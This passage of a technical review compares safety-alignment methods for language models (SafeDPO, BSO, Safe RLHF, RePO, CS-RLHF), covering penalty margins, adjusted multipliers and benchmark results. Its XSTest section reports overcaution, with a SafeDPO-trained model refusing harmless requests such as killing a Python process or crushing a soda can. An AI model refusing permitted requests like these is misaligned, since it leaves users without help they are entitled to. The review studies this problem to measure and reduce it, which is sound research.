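DPO requires only the ranking of the two replies in each pair under $r_c$, not the value of $r_c$, which can't be computed because $r$ is unknown. When exactly one reply is unsafe, the safety labels determine this ranking. Each training example contains a prompt, two replies, a label for the more helpful reply, and a yes/no safety label for each reply.

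| Preferred reply | Other reply | Winner under $r_c$ | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | the more helpful one, as before | keeps the pair |
| safe | unsafe | the safe one, always | keeps the pair |
| unsafe | safe | the safe one, always | swaps the labels |
| unsafe | unsafe | undefined | drops the pair |

In the car example, if an annotator prefers the full instructions to the flat refusal, SafeDPO reverses that preference. It keeps a preference for safe partial help over the refusal, so training still favors partial help.

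Kim and colleagues prove that the ordinary DPO loss on the relabelled pairs equals the loss on the pairs annotators would have produced if they had judged with $r_c$. This is straightforward for pairs with one unsafe reply, because that reply has a reward of minus infinity, so with probability 1 it loses to any reply whose reward is finite. For pairs with two unsafe replies, the difference in rewards is minus infinity minus minus infinity, which is undefined, and the proof assumes the data contain no such pairs.

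SafeDPO drops pairs in which both replies are flagged as unsafe. A finite penalty would keep them. Subtracting the same constant from both scores leaves the difference unchanged, so training would still favour the more helpful unsafe reply. Dropping the pair removes that preference, much as giving every unsafe reply the same low reward does. Nguyen and colleagues justify dropping these pairs on the ground that the ideal model gives both replies a probability near zero, so their order carries no useful signal. Before training reaches that point, however, dropping them discards information. If a prompt appears in the data only with unsafe replies, the model learns nothing from it under SafeDPO.

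### How the margin relates to the penalty C

For a pair with chosen reply $y_c$ and rejected reply $y_r$, let $u$ be the reward gap that the trained model implies, which is the quantity inside σ in DPO's loss, $-\log\sigma(u)$. SafeDPO keeps this loss when both replies are safe, and uses $-\log\sigma(u-\Delta)$ when only the rejected reply is unsafe. In the second case, the loss stays high until $u$ is well above Δ.

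Kim and colleagues introduce Δ as a practical aid, because relabelling alone might suppress unsafe replies only gradually. In BSO (short for Bregman Safety Optimization), Nguyen and colleagues derive it from a subtracted penalty $r - C\,s$. The helpfulness labels reflect gaps in $r$ alone, while the model should end up with gaps in $r - C\,s$. To compare the model with the labels, the loss has to take the penalty back out of $u$, which gives

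$$-\log \sigma\big(u + C\,(s_c - s_r)\big).$$

If the chosen reply is safe and the rejected one unsafe, $s_c - s_r$ is −1 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(u - C)$. This is SafeDPO's loss with Δ equal to C.

In the running example, the unsafe reply has a reward advantage of 2. Suppose the penalty C is 5, many annotators judge the same pair, and the developer swaps nothing. The average loss is then lowest when the safe reply leads by 3 points, the penalty minus the unsafe reply's advantage. So on unswapped data, Δ equals C.

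After swapping, however, every label favours the safe reply, so the loss on the pair is $\log(1+e^{5-u})$, which keeps falling as $u$ grows and has no minimum at any finite gap. The swapped labels are already equivalent to an infinite penalty, even without the margin. To imitate a penalty of 5 by relabelling alone, the developer would have to leave about 5% of the labels favouring the unsafe reply, since a total gap of 3 corresponds to a 95% preference for the safe one.

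Kim and colleagues prove that Δ leaves the set of optimal solutions unchanged, because the optimal model already gives unsafe replies zero probability and requiring a larger lead over them cannot alter it. This is correct for a model that can fit every pair perfectly and trains without limit. A real model gives every reply some positive probability and stops after a few passes through the data, and Δ can affect where it ends up. One set of parameters also has to fit all the pairs, so Δ affects how much of each update goes to safety.

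In the gradient, a mixed pair has weight $\sigma(\Delta - u)$ and a pair of safe replies has weight $\sigma(-u)$. At the start of training $u$ is zero, so both weights are 0.5 without a margin. Setting $\Delta = 10$ raises the mixed pair's weight to almost exactly 1. Once the model has learned a gap of $u = 2$ on both kinds of pair, the safe pair's weight has dropped to 0.12, while the mixed pair's is still above 0.999, more than eight times as large.

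The margin is also larger than it looks, because $u$ multiplies the log-probabilities by β, which is 0.1 in SafeDPO's main runs. At that value, a mixed pair keeps more than half its maximum weight until the odds of the safe reply against the unsafe one reach $e^{100}$ times their value under the reference model.

### SafeDPO's results

The main experiments use PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Kim and colleagues first applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on this dataset. They used the resulting model as the reference model for SafeDPO and for the baselines they trained themselves. They then ran SafeDPO for three passes through the data with Δ = 10.

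Each model answered every test prompt once. A reward model scored helpfulness, and its scores were rescaled so that the reference model gets 0 and DPO on helpfulness labels gets 10. A cost model scored safety, with a cost of zero or less counting as harmless, and GPT-4 gave a second safety judgement. DPO on harmlessness rankings trains on labels of which reply is safer and ignores helpfulness.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmless, cost model | Harmless, GPT-4 |
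|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (SFT) | 0.0 | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 10.0 | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness rankings | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% |

SafeDPO was safer than Safe RLHF and slightly more helpful. Across three random seeds, its normalised helpfulness averaged 4.4, against 3.2 for Safe RLHF, and its cost scores were lower and varied less. SafeDPO took about 23 minutes to train, while Safe RLHF took nearly ten hours, including training its reward and cost models.

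The harmless ratio stayed between 95.5% and 97.9% for five models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, with the same settings for each.

Five annotators also judged two replies from each of three models to 100 test questions. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's replies safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the reference model. They rated 86.8% of the reference model's replies helpful, compared with about 50% for both safety-trained models. The annotators were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, whereas GPT-4 tended to mark harmful replies as unhelpful even when they answered the question. Many of the test questions are requests for something harmful, so safety training should somewhat lower helpfulness scores that ignore safety.

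In extra runs that separate the effects of the method's steps, Kim and colleagues added the margin to three versions of DPO without SafeDPO's relabelling. They used the cost model to measure the share of harmless replies.

| Training pairs | Δ = 0 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels, unchanged | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Pairs with an unsafe preferred reply removed | 50.5% | 62.1% |
| Harmlessness rankings | 76.8% | 93.9% |

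The first row shows the finite penalty alone, since it adds a margin without swapping labels. With C = 10 and β = 0.1, the exact solution would divide the odds of an unsafe reply by $e^{100}$, yet nearly half the replies were still unsafe.

The gap probably comes from the data. The theory relies on many annotators judging the same pair and some of them choosing the safe reply. When the data holds only one judgement per pair, a pair labelled in favour of the unsafe reply never trains the model to prefer the safe one. The margin only cuts that pair's weight to about 0.00005, which effectively removes it from training. Pairs with two unsafe replies keep their full weight and still teach the model to prefer the more helpful of the two.

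Removing all pairs with an unsafe preferred reply raised the harmless ratio at Δ = 10 to 62.1%. SafeDPO, which uses the remaining pairs plus the swapped ones, reached about 97%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from reversing the pairs in which helpfulness favoured the unsafe reply. Kim and colleagues similarly conclude that the margin alone is not enough. They describe its gains as modest, but in the harmlessness rankings it added 17 points and brought DPO within four points of SafeDPO.

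They also varied SafeDPO's own margin Δ over 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The harmless ratio was comparable to Safe RLHF's even at Δ = 0, and it stayed high at all five settings. At Δ = 50, helpfulness deteriorated. They attribute this to a large Δ holding the sigmoid in the gradient near 1, so that training pushes the unsafe reply's probability down at full strength whatever the model has already learned. Earlier work had linked such updates to degenerate text.

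The size of the push cannot be the whole explanation, because the initial weight is already 0.993 at Δ = 5. Raising Δ from 20 to 50 mainly makes the push last longer. The two settings give almost identical gradients until a pair's gap approaches 20, so either some pairs reached gaps of that size or the damage at 50 was partly chance. At β = 0.1, a gap of 20 means that the log-odds between the two replies have moved by 200, which is 2 per token if the whole change falls on one 100-token reply. A developer can log $u$ for mixed pairs during training to check whether the push ever stops.

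### The XSTest comparison

XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about killing a character in a video game. Kim and colleagues ran all their models on it, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, and counted both partial and full refusals of safe prompts as over-refusal. This is the closest published test of a hard flag against graded safety signals on the same training data.

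| Method | Safety signal in training | Over-refusal | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | none | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, unsafe preferred replies removed | flags, as a filter | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness rankings | which reply is safer | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | graded cost model | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | a separate safety stage after helpfulness | 2.4% | 86% |
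| P-SACPO | a variant of SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | flags, with swapped pairs and a margin | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 8. This difference is larger than chance would explain, since the 95% intervals for the refusal rates are about 9% to 17% for SafeDPO and about 2% to 6% for Safe RLHF. On the 200 unsafe prompts, Safe RLHF gave 31 unsafe replies and SafeDPO gave none, though SafeDPO's result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

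Whether SafeDPO or Safe RLHF is better depends on the requests the model will get. If 100 of 10,000 requests are like XSTest's unsafe prompts and 1,000 are like its safe ones, choosing SafeDPO would avoid about 15 unsafe replies but add 92 unnecessary refusals.

Kim and colleagues argue that a model trained with SafeDPO may become cautious when a harmless prompt looks like a harmful one, because SafeDPO aims to give unsafe replies zero probability. Methods that only limit the average safety cost can leave a little probability on doubtful replies, which makes refusals rarer but lets some unsafe replies through.

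The exact solution does not predict that caution, because even an infinite penalty leaves the ranking of safe replies unchanged. The over-refusal must come from how the model generalises from its training pairs, or from wrong safety labels. Kim and colleagues' examples suggest the first cause. Asked how to kill a Python process, SafeDPO advised against it and suggested an IT professional, and asked how to crush an empty soda can, it told the user to consult an adult. They conclude that the model may rely on trigger words such as "kill" and "crush". They also dispute some of the scoring. The benchmark's criteria could count the model's refusal to give Princess Leia's private email address as over-refusal, but an invented address might belong to a real person.

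The methods in this comparison differ in more than the kind of safety signal they use. Safe RLHF trains with PPO on newly generated replies, DPO on harmlessness rankings ignores helpfulness, and the two SACPO models are public checkpoints trained by their developers. The comparison also includes only one setting of each method. A higher weight on safety would presumably bring the graded methods' results closer to SafeDPO's, and a smaller Δ might bring SafeDPO's results closer to theirs.

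Some evidence on soft safety scores comes from PeCAN, which adds a weighted safety score to helpfulness and builds training pairs from the total. Kim and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model at three weights on the same dataset, and tested on the PKU prompts. At a weight of 0.15, helpfulness was 5.4 and 48% of replies were harmless. At 3.2, 91% were harmless, but helpfulness fell to 0.6. SafeDPO did better than the high-weight run on both measures, with 97% harmless replies and a helpfulness of 4.9. These results favour SafeDPO's hard penalty, although the test prompts were not designed to detect over-refusal.

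An outside replication found the same weakness in SafeDPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, retrained it on eight open model families of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, using the published default settings and the same PKU data. They used different tests, covering harmful requests (four sets), borderline harmless requests (two sets) and general quality (several sets). Averaged over the models, SafeDPO and plain DPO were among the safest methods, but models trained with either one refused more harmless requests and wrote worse replies. IPO, a DPO variant that trains each pair towards a fixed gap, resisted over-refusal but improved safety only slightly.

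Their plain DPO baseline learned from pairs built with the same safety labels but had no margin, so the margin alone cannot explain the refusals. The yes/no labels or DPO's own training behaviour must contribute. Cherednichenko and Klypa point to DPO's training behaviour. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so training can lower it by making both replies less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. On a Gemma model, the probability of the preferred replies fell sharply during training with DPO and SafeDPO.

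Suan, the alternative they propose, adds a constant margin of 1 to the gap inside the loss, where SafeDPO subtracts Δ, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly lose their weight sooner. A separate term keeps both replies' probabilities near the reference model's. In their tests, Suan came close to DPO's safety without the extra refusals. Suan's designers ran the comparison and tuned only Suan's settings, so the result needs independent confirmation, but it suggests that a constant push on pairs the model has already learned is one source of the damage.

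In their sweep of β on a Llama model, changing β in DPO and SafeDPO did not reliably control how far the model moved from its starting point. This matters for setting a margin because the exact solution depends on the ratio C/β, but a direct-training run can't be relied on to follow that ratio.

### The BSO sweep

Nguyen and colleagues use the same swap and drop but explain them differently. They argue that a very large C makes the loss numerically unstable, because the penalty enters through a factor $e^{C}$ that explodes or vanishes. Relabelling the data has the effect of a large C, so the loss needs only a moderate one.

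They then replace the logistic loss with others that have the same ideal solution. Each loss gives a pair a weight that depends on $R = e^{-(u + C(s_c - s_r))}$, which is $e^{C-u}$ for a mixed pair and $e^{-u}$ for a pair of safe replies. SafeDPO's logistic loss has the weight $R/(1+R)$, which never exceeds 1. Their preferred loss has

$$\frac{R^{\lambda+1} + R^{-\lambda}}{4},$$

with λ = 0.2 in the main runs. It matches SafeDPO's weight of 0.5 at $R = 1$, so pairs of safe replies start out the same, but it grows without limit as $R$ increases.

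They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, setting C to 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 45 and 50. Small values kept helpfulness high but improved safety only slightly. C = 30 gave the best balance, with a harmless ratio slightly above SafeDPO's. At 40 and above, helpfulness fell and the extra caution no longer made the model safer.

C = 30 is far above the value the exact solution requires in the running example. For one unsafe reply in a thousand, that value is 7.5 at β = 1 and about 2.6 at β = 0.1. Since the swap in BSO has already reversed every conflicting pair, C mainly determines how much weight those pairs get and for how long.

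That choice affects the two losses very differently. The table shows a mixed pair's weight at the start of training, calculated from the published formulas.

| C or Δ | SafeDPO (logistic) | BSO, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 101 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 41,000 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 6.6 billion |
| 30 | 1.00 | about $10^{15}$ |

SafeDPO's initial weight barely changes as the margin goes from 5 to 20, which is the main reason the method looks insensitive to the margin. In BSO, a single mixed pair can outweigh everything else in its batch. BSO's training code also limits the size of each update, so the helpfulness pairs in that batch then contribute almost nothing. This is the direct-training counterpart of the reward distortion that a large penalty causes in GRPO. A mixed pair's weight falls as its gap approaches C, so safety dominates for more of the run when C is larger. That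 would explain why helpfulness suffers at high values of C.

The λ sweep fits this account, because a higher λ makes the weight on mixed pairs grow faster. With C fixed at 30, results were best at λ = 0.2, declined gradually at 0.3 and 0.5, and collapsed at 0.6 and 1.0.

The weights do not explain the result at the other end of the sweep. At C = 5, BSO pushes mixed pairs harder than SafeDPO does at any margin, yet its safety barely improved, whereas SafeDPO was already safe at Δ = 0. The remaining differences are in the setup. The Qwen model is much smaller than Kim and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model and started from a public checkpoint, without the preliminary tuning on the safety dataset. The BSO paper's list of settings also omits β, so the two sweeps can't be compared in the same units.

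### One dataset and related judges

Both sweeps trained and tested on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, and the outside replication also trained on it. The dataset's helpfulness labels lean towards safe replies. Kim and colleagues say that when a user asks how to abuse a pet unnoticed, for example, a reply suggesting ways to deal with frustration would often be labelled the more helpful one. Helpfulness and safety therefore conflict less than in data where annotators reward whatever answers the question, and a setting that works on this dataset may be too weak for such data.

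The scores in both sweeps may also be biased by the automatic judges. The reward and cost models that produced them come from the same developers as the dataset, so SafeDPO's training labels and the cost model probably share a view of what counts as unsafe, which would favour SafeDPO. Kim and colleagues found a stronger effect of this kind when they switched to an older pair of judges, closely related to the models that had trained Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF's helpfulness score rose to 10 and SafeDPO's was only 1.3, although the newer judges had put SafeDPO ahead. The human ratings are some check on this bias, since they put SafeDPO level with Safe RLHF on safety, but they cover only the default margin.

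It is also unclear whether the best margin changes with model size, because the BSO sweep used a half-billion-parameter model and the comparison from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters kept the SafeDPO settings fixed. Nguyen and colleagues expect the best setting to vary with the model, the data and the evaluation.

The sweeps also don't show how over-refusal changes with the margin, because they report only helpfulness and safety, and the published XSTest result is for Δ = 10. If most of the 12.4% over-refusal remained at Δ = 0, the swapped pairs would be responsible and lowering the margin would not help. If it fell to the 3% or 4% of the graded methods while harmful replies stayed rare, the margin would be responsible for most of the over-refusal that seems to come from the hard penalty. Kim and colleagues' run took under half an hour on their hardware, so a developer can train at Δ = 0, 2 and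 10 and compare refusals before choosing a value.

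## Fixed penalties and multipliers that adjust during training

For every penalty discussed so far, the developer chooses the size before training. The developer can instead set a limit on harm and have the training code adjust the weight on the safety cost, called the multiplier λ, to meet that limit as the model changes. Safe RLHF reports that an adjusted multiplier beat every fixed weight tested, but the later CS-RLHF paper reports that a fixed penalty works better than an adjusted multiplier.

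### A limit on average cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Annotators marked each reply as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked replies to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings alone, and the cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. If $y_1$ is the more harmful reply in a pair, the cost model's loss is

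$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_1)-c(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\ell_1 c(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\ell_2 c(y_2)\big),$$

where $c$ is the cost score and the label $\ell$ is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The label terms push unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below it, which gives zero a meaning that it lacks in a pairwise reward model. When the team left out the label terms, the model still ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels.

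Ideally, no reply would have a cost above zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, Dai and colleagues limited the average instead, maximising helpfulness while keeping the mean cost of the model's replies at or below a limit $d$. They set $d$ to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to −3 in the other two. After each step, the code compares a moving average of the cost, $\bar c_k$, with the limit and updates the multiplier:

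$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k-d).$$

λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Because λ also appears on the right-hand side of the update rule, it rises faster than it falls. In the first round, λ started at 1, with α = 0.01. From there, λ would double in about 25 steps if the average cost stayed 2 points above the limit, but would take about 50 steps to halve if the cost stayed 2 points below.

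Safe RLHF also divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ. Working through its formulas, the reward that PPO maximises is

$$\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}$$

minus the usual KL penalty at an unchanged β. A larger λ therefore moves weight from helpfulness to safety without increasing the total. At λ = 1 each has half the weight, and at λ = 9 safety has 90%. This keeps the reward from swamping the KL term when λ is large.

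Over three rounds, each with newly collected data, the share of replies to the team's test prompts that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.1% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.5%. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. The drop cannot all be due to the multiplier, because the team also added prompts that had succeeded in attacks on the earlier models.

### The seven fixed weights

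Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF, which adjusts the multiplier during training, with training on the reward $r-\nu c$, where the weight ν was fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They measured how often each trained model beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 were too low and weights of 5, 10 and 100 were too high, so each of these runs improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but those models still did worse than Safe RLHF. The team chose the best checkpoint in the same way for every method, so a poor stopping point for the fixed-weight runs is unlikely to explain the result.

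This sweep does not test a constant penalty on flagged replies, because the cost varies in degree and can be negative. In the car example, suppose the cost is 6 for full compliance, −4 for safe partial help and −14 for a flat refusal. (These numbers are invented, but Safe RLHF's cost scores range over tens of points.) The last two columns use the cost only when it is above zero.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Cost | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 1, cost above zero only | Weight 10, cost above zero only |
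|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 3.0 | 6 | 1.8 | −3.0 | −57.0 | −3.0 | −57.0 |
| Safe partial help | 1.5 | −4 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 41.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Flat refusal | −1.0 | −14 | 1.8 | 13.0 | 139.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

With the full cost, partial help ranks first only for weights between 0.15 and 0.25. Above 0.25, the refusal ranks first, as it did earlier under a heavily weighted soft score. If only costs above zero count, partial help ranks first at any weight above 0.25. The failure of ν = 100 is therefore not evidence against subtracting a large constant from the reward of unsafe replies.

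The sweep also changed the effect of the KL term. The formula $r-\nu c$ is not divided by 1 + ν, so at ν = 100 gaps in the combined reward are about a hundred times as large as gaps in the cost, while β stays at 0.1 (Safe RLHF's setting). If the fixed-weight runs used that formula and that β, the KL term hardly restrained the models with high weights. Part of the adjusted multiplier's advantage may therefore come from this difference in scale.

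### How very safe replies offset unsafe ones

A limit on average cost lets very safe replies make up for unsafe ones. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation. In their example, one reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average, −2.5, meets a limit of zero, although the second reply is unsafe.

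The same thing can happen among the replies to a single prompt. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give each of the three replies in the table, β is 1 and the limit on average cost is zero. In the exact solution, λ is about 0.12. The model then gives full compliance 51% of the time, partial help 39% and the refusal 11%, and the average cost is exactly zero. A multiplier adjusted during training would not rise further, because the average cost already meets the limit, even though the model gives the full instructions in about half its replies.

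A lower limit reduces the problem but does not remove it. If safe replies have an average cost of −12 and unsafe ones an average cost of 8, a limit of 0 on the average cost allows 60% of replies to be unsafe, and a limit of −3 still allows 45%. Peng and colleagues observed this when they trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Training under the average limit made it no safer.

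Their remedy, RePO, counts only costs above zero and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r-\lambda\max(c,0)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Negative costs count as zero, so a safe reply with a cost of −14 can no longer offset an unsafe one. λ rises with the average of the counted costs, up to a cap, and never falls. Unlike a hard penalty, this one starts at zero at the threshold and grows with severity. If two unsafe replies each have a reward advantage of 2, one with a cost of 0.5 keeps part of that advantage until λ reaches 4, whereas one with a cost of 8 loses it all at λ = 0.25.

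RePO's training code differs from this formula. It splits each batch by whether the cost is above zero, then trains on helpfulness alone for the safe replies and on helpfulness minus λ times the cost advantage for the unsafe ones. The cost advantage is roughly the reply's cost minus the value function's prediction for that prompt, and the value function is trained on the full cost, including negative values. If replies to a prompt usually cost −12, an unsafe reply that costs 5 has an advantage of about 17, so the code penalises it far more heavily than the formula would. If replies usually cost 8, a reply with the same cost of 5 has an advantage of about −3, and the cost term makes it more likely. The method therefore works best when the model is already mostly safe.

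Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a staged variant of DPO, starting from two models. The table gives each model's average cost, the share of its replies that the cost model rated safe, and the share that GPT-4 rated safe on a different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.2 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
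| | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.3 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.9 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | none | 7.5 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.1 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | −12.4 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF models show the offsetting. On Llama, the average cost is almost 7 points below zero, yet the cost model rates nearly a quarter of the replies unsafe. RePO kept average helpfulness slightly above the starting model's, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it by about a point. The Llama rows are a fairer comparison than the Alpaca rows, because Peng and colleagues trained all three methods on Llama but used published Safe RLHF and SACPO models for Alpaca. GPT-4's ratings, which favour RePO by a wide margin, are better evidence than the cost model's, because RePO was trained on that same cost model.

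Other methods keep a limit but change the statistic it applies to. A risk-averse limit applies to the worst part of the cost distribution. In Peng and colleagues' two-reply example, the average over the worst half of the replies is 5, so a limit of zero would catch the unsafe reply. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes two other replacements for the average limit. HC-RLHF uses a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD requires the model's whole distribution of costs to dominate another. In the simplest form of dominance, the share of replies above any given cost must be no larger than in a reference distribution. Replies with costs of −10 and 5 would fail against a reference whose replies all cost −2.5. The averages are equal, but half of the replies are above zero and none of the reference's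 are. Dominance offers little protection if the reference distribution contains many unsafe replies.

### CS-RLHF's fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* changes both the cost model and the training objective. The new cost model is a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, trained as a classifier on 2,500 replies labeled safe or unsafe, without rankings. It outputs the probability that a reply is unsafe.

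The argument against rankings is that they can push a safe reply's cost above zero. With $K$ replies to a prompt there are $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels as $K$ grows. In the paper's example, a safe reply that annotators consistently rank as more harmful than another safe reply ends up with a cost of 0.1 once there are about five replies. But the count of $K$ labels is wrong for Safe RLHF's published loss, which includes the labels of both replies in every comparison. If the safer reply has a cost of −0.9, as in the example, that loss gives the other reply a cost of −0.45, on the safe side of zero.

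On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, Safe RLHF's cost model called 422 of the 466 safe replies unsafe. The new classifier, which the team had retrained on Safe RLHF's data for this test, called 22 of the safe replies unsafe and missed 8 of the 534 unsafe ones. The cost model's results imply 58% accuracy, whereas Dai and colleagues report 85% to 96% for their cost models. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or interpreted its scores differently.

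CS-RLHF's objective subtracts a penalty only when the average cost is over the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\;0\big).$$

λ stays fixed throughout. Despite the term "fixed penalty", this is not a hard penalty on each unsafe reply, because the maximum applies to the average, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* says explicitly that the method enforces safety in expectation. In training, the code computes the average for each batch and switches the whole cost term on or off. If a batch contains four replies and the limit is 0.4, one plainly unsafe reply among three harmless ones brings the average to only about 0.25, so the cost term stays off and nothing pushes against that reply.

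The guarantee is that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the reward. To derive it, let $\hat\pi$ be the model that maximises CS-RLHF's objective, $\pi^*$ the most helpful model within the limit, and $v$ the amount by which $\hat\pi$ exceeds the limit. Because $\pi^*$ pays no penalty and $\hat\pi$ is at least as good under the objective,

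$$J(\hat\pi)-\lambda v\;\ge\;J(\pi^*),\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\le\frac{J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)}{\lambda},$$

where $J$ is the average reward. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the numerator can be as large as $2R_{\max}$, so the condition should be $\lambda\ge 2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. The published proof gets half of that by assuming that $J(\pi^*)$ is at least zero, which does not follow from its assumptions.

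An example shows why the missing factor of 2 matters. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the published condition gives λ = 10. Suppose a safe reply has a reward of −1 and exactly meets the limit, while an unsafe reply has a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.19. The unsafe reply scores 1 − 10 × 0.19 = −0.9, which is higher than the safe reply's −1, so the highest-scoring model exceeds the limit by almost twice ε. At λ = 20, the unsafe reply scores −2.8, which is lower than the safe reply's score.

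The theorem also leaves out the KL term that CS-RLHF uses in training. Including it adds β times the KL divergence of $\pi^*$ to the numerator. If every prompt has safe replies with a total reference probability of at least δ, a numerator of $2R_{\max}+\beta\ln(1/\delta)$ is large enough, because a model could meet the limit by giving only those replies.

The guarantee is weak at the settings the team used. The main runs had λ = 20. If rewards range over ±10, the corrected bound allows the probability to exceed its limit by up to 2 × 10 / 20 = 1, which is no constraint, because a probability can never exceed a non-negative limit by more than 1. Keeping the excess to 0.01 would require λ = 2,000.

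The listed limits, $d$ = −0.4 and −0.5, are also puzzling because the cost is a probability and so is always above them. With these values, the penalty would never switch off, and CS-RLHF would be an ordinary fixed weight on a soft score. If the minus sign is only notation and the limits are 0.4 and 0.5, replies could average a 40% or 50% probability of being unsafe before the penalty switched on. The loss in the appendix also gives the cost term the opposite sign from the gradient formula in the main text, which would reward higher cost, so implementations should use the sign in the gradient formula.

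The appendix varies λ in only one comparison, which sets a multiplier adjusted between 3 and 10 against a fixed λ of 30. With the adjusted multiplier, nearly half of the previously unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around safety training) became safe. With λ fixed at 30, every reply scored as safe, but helpfulness fell considerably. The comparison changes both the size of the weight and the rule for setting it, so it cannot show which one mattered. Testing a fixed λ of 5 or an adjusted λ that could reach 30 would have separated the two effects.

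The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that combined each cost model with each objective. Human evaluators and WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, judged one reply from each trained model to each of the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe, human judges | Safe and helpful, human judges | Safe, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
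| Safe RLHF | adjusted multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | adjusted multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Changing only the objective raised the share of responses that human judges rated safe by 10.5 points, barely more than chance would explain with 200 prompts. Changing only the cost model raised it by 14 points, and changing both raised it by 34.5. The size of the combined effect may partly reflect a difference in scale. CS-RLHF's cost is a probability and spans one point, while Safe RLHF's spans tens, so a λ of 20 on the former is comparable to a λ of about 1 on the latter. A setup tuned for the wider scale may have been too weak for the narrower one, which would have lowered the safe share when the new classifier was paired with the adjusted multiplier.

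On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred CS-RLHF's replies to Safe RLHF's 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a preference.

Dai and colleagues had found, in contrast, that using a safety classifier's raw output as the cost improved harmlessness far less than using their cost model. Their classifier and the one in CS-RLHF were trained on different data, and CS-RLHF uses a probability instead of the raw output, so the results do not settle whether a cost model should learn from rankings.

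### Choosing the multiplier before using it

LARA, a method from Chittepu and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged and picks among its replies using the score $r-\lambda c$, with λ chosen beforehand on a small set of prompts. Its mathematics also applies to training because the method is based on the exact solution to Safe RLHF's optimization problem.

For a given λ, the exact solution is the earlier formula with $r-\lambda c$ as the total reward. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the best λ minimises a convex function of one variable, and that its slope is the limit minus the model's average cost. The average cost therefore never rises as λ rises, so a binary search can find the λ at which it equals the limit. If the model meets the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed.

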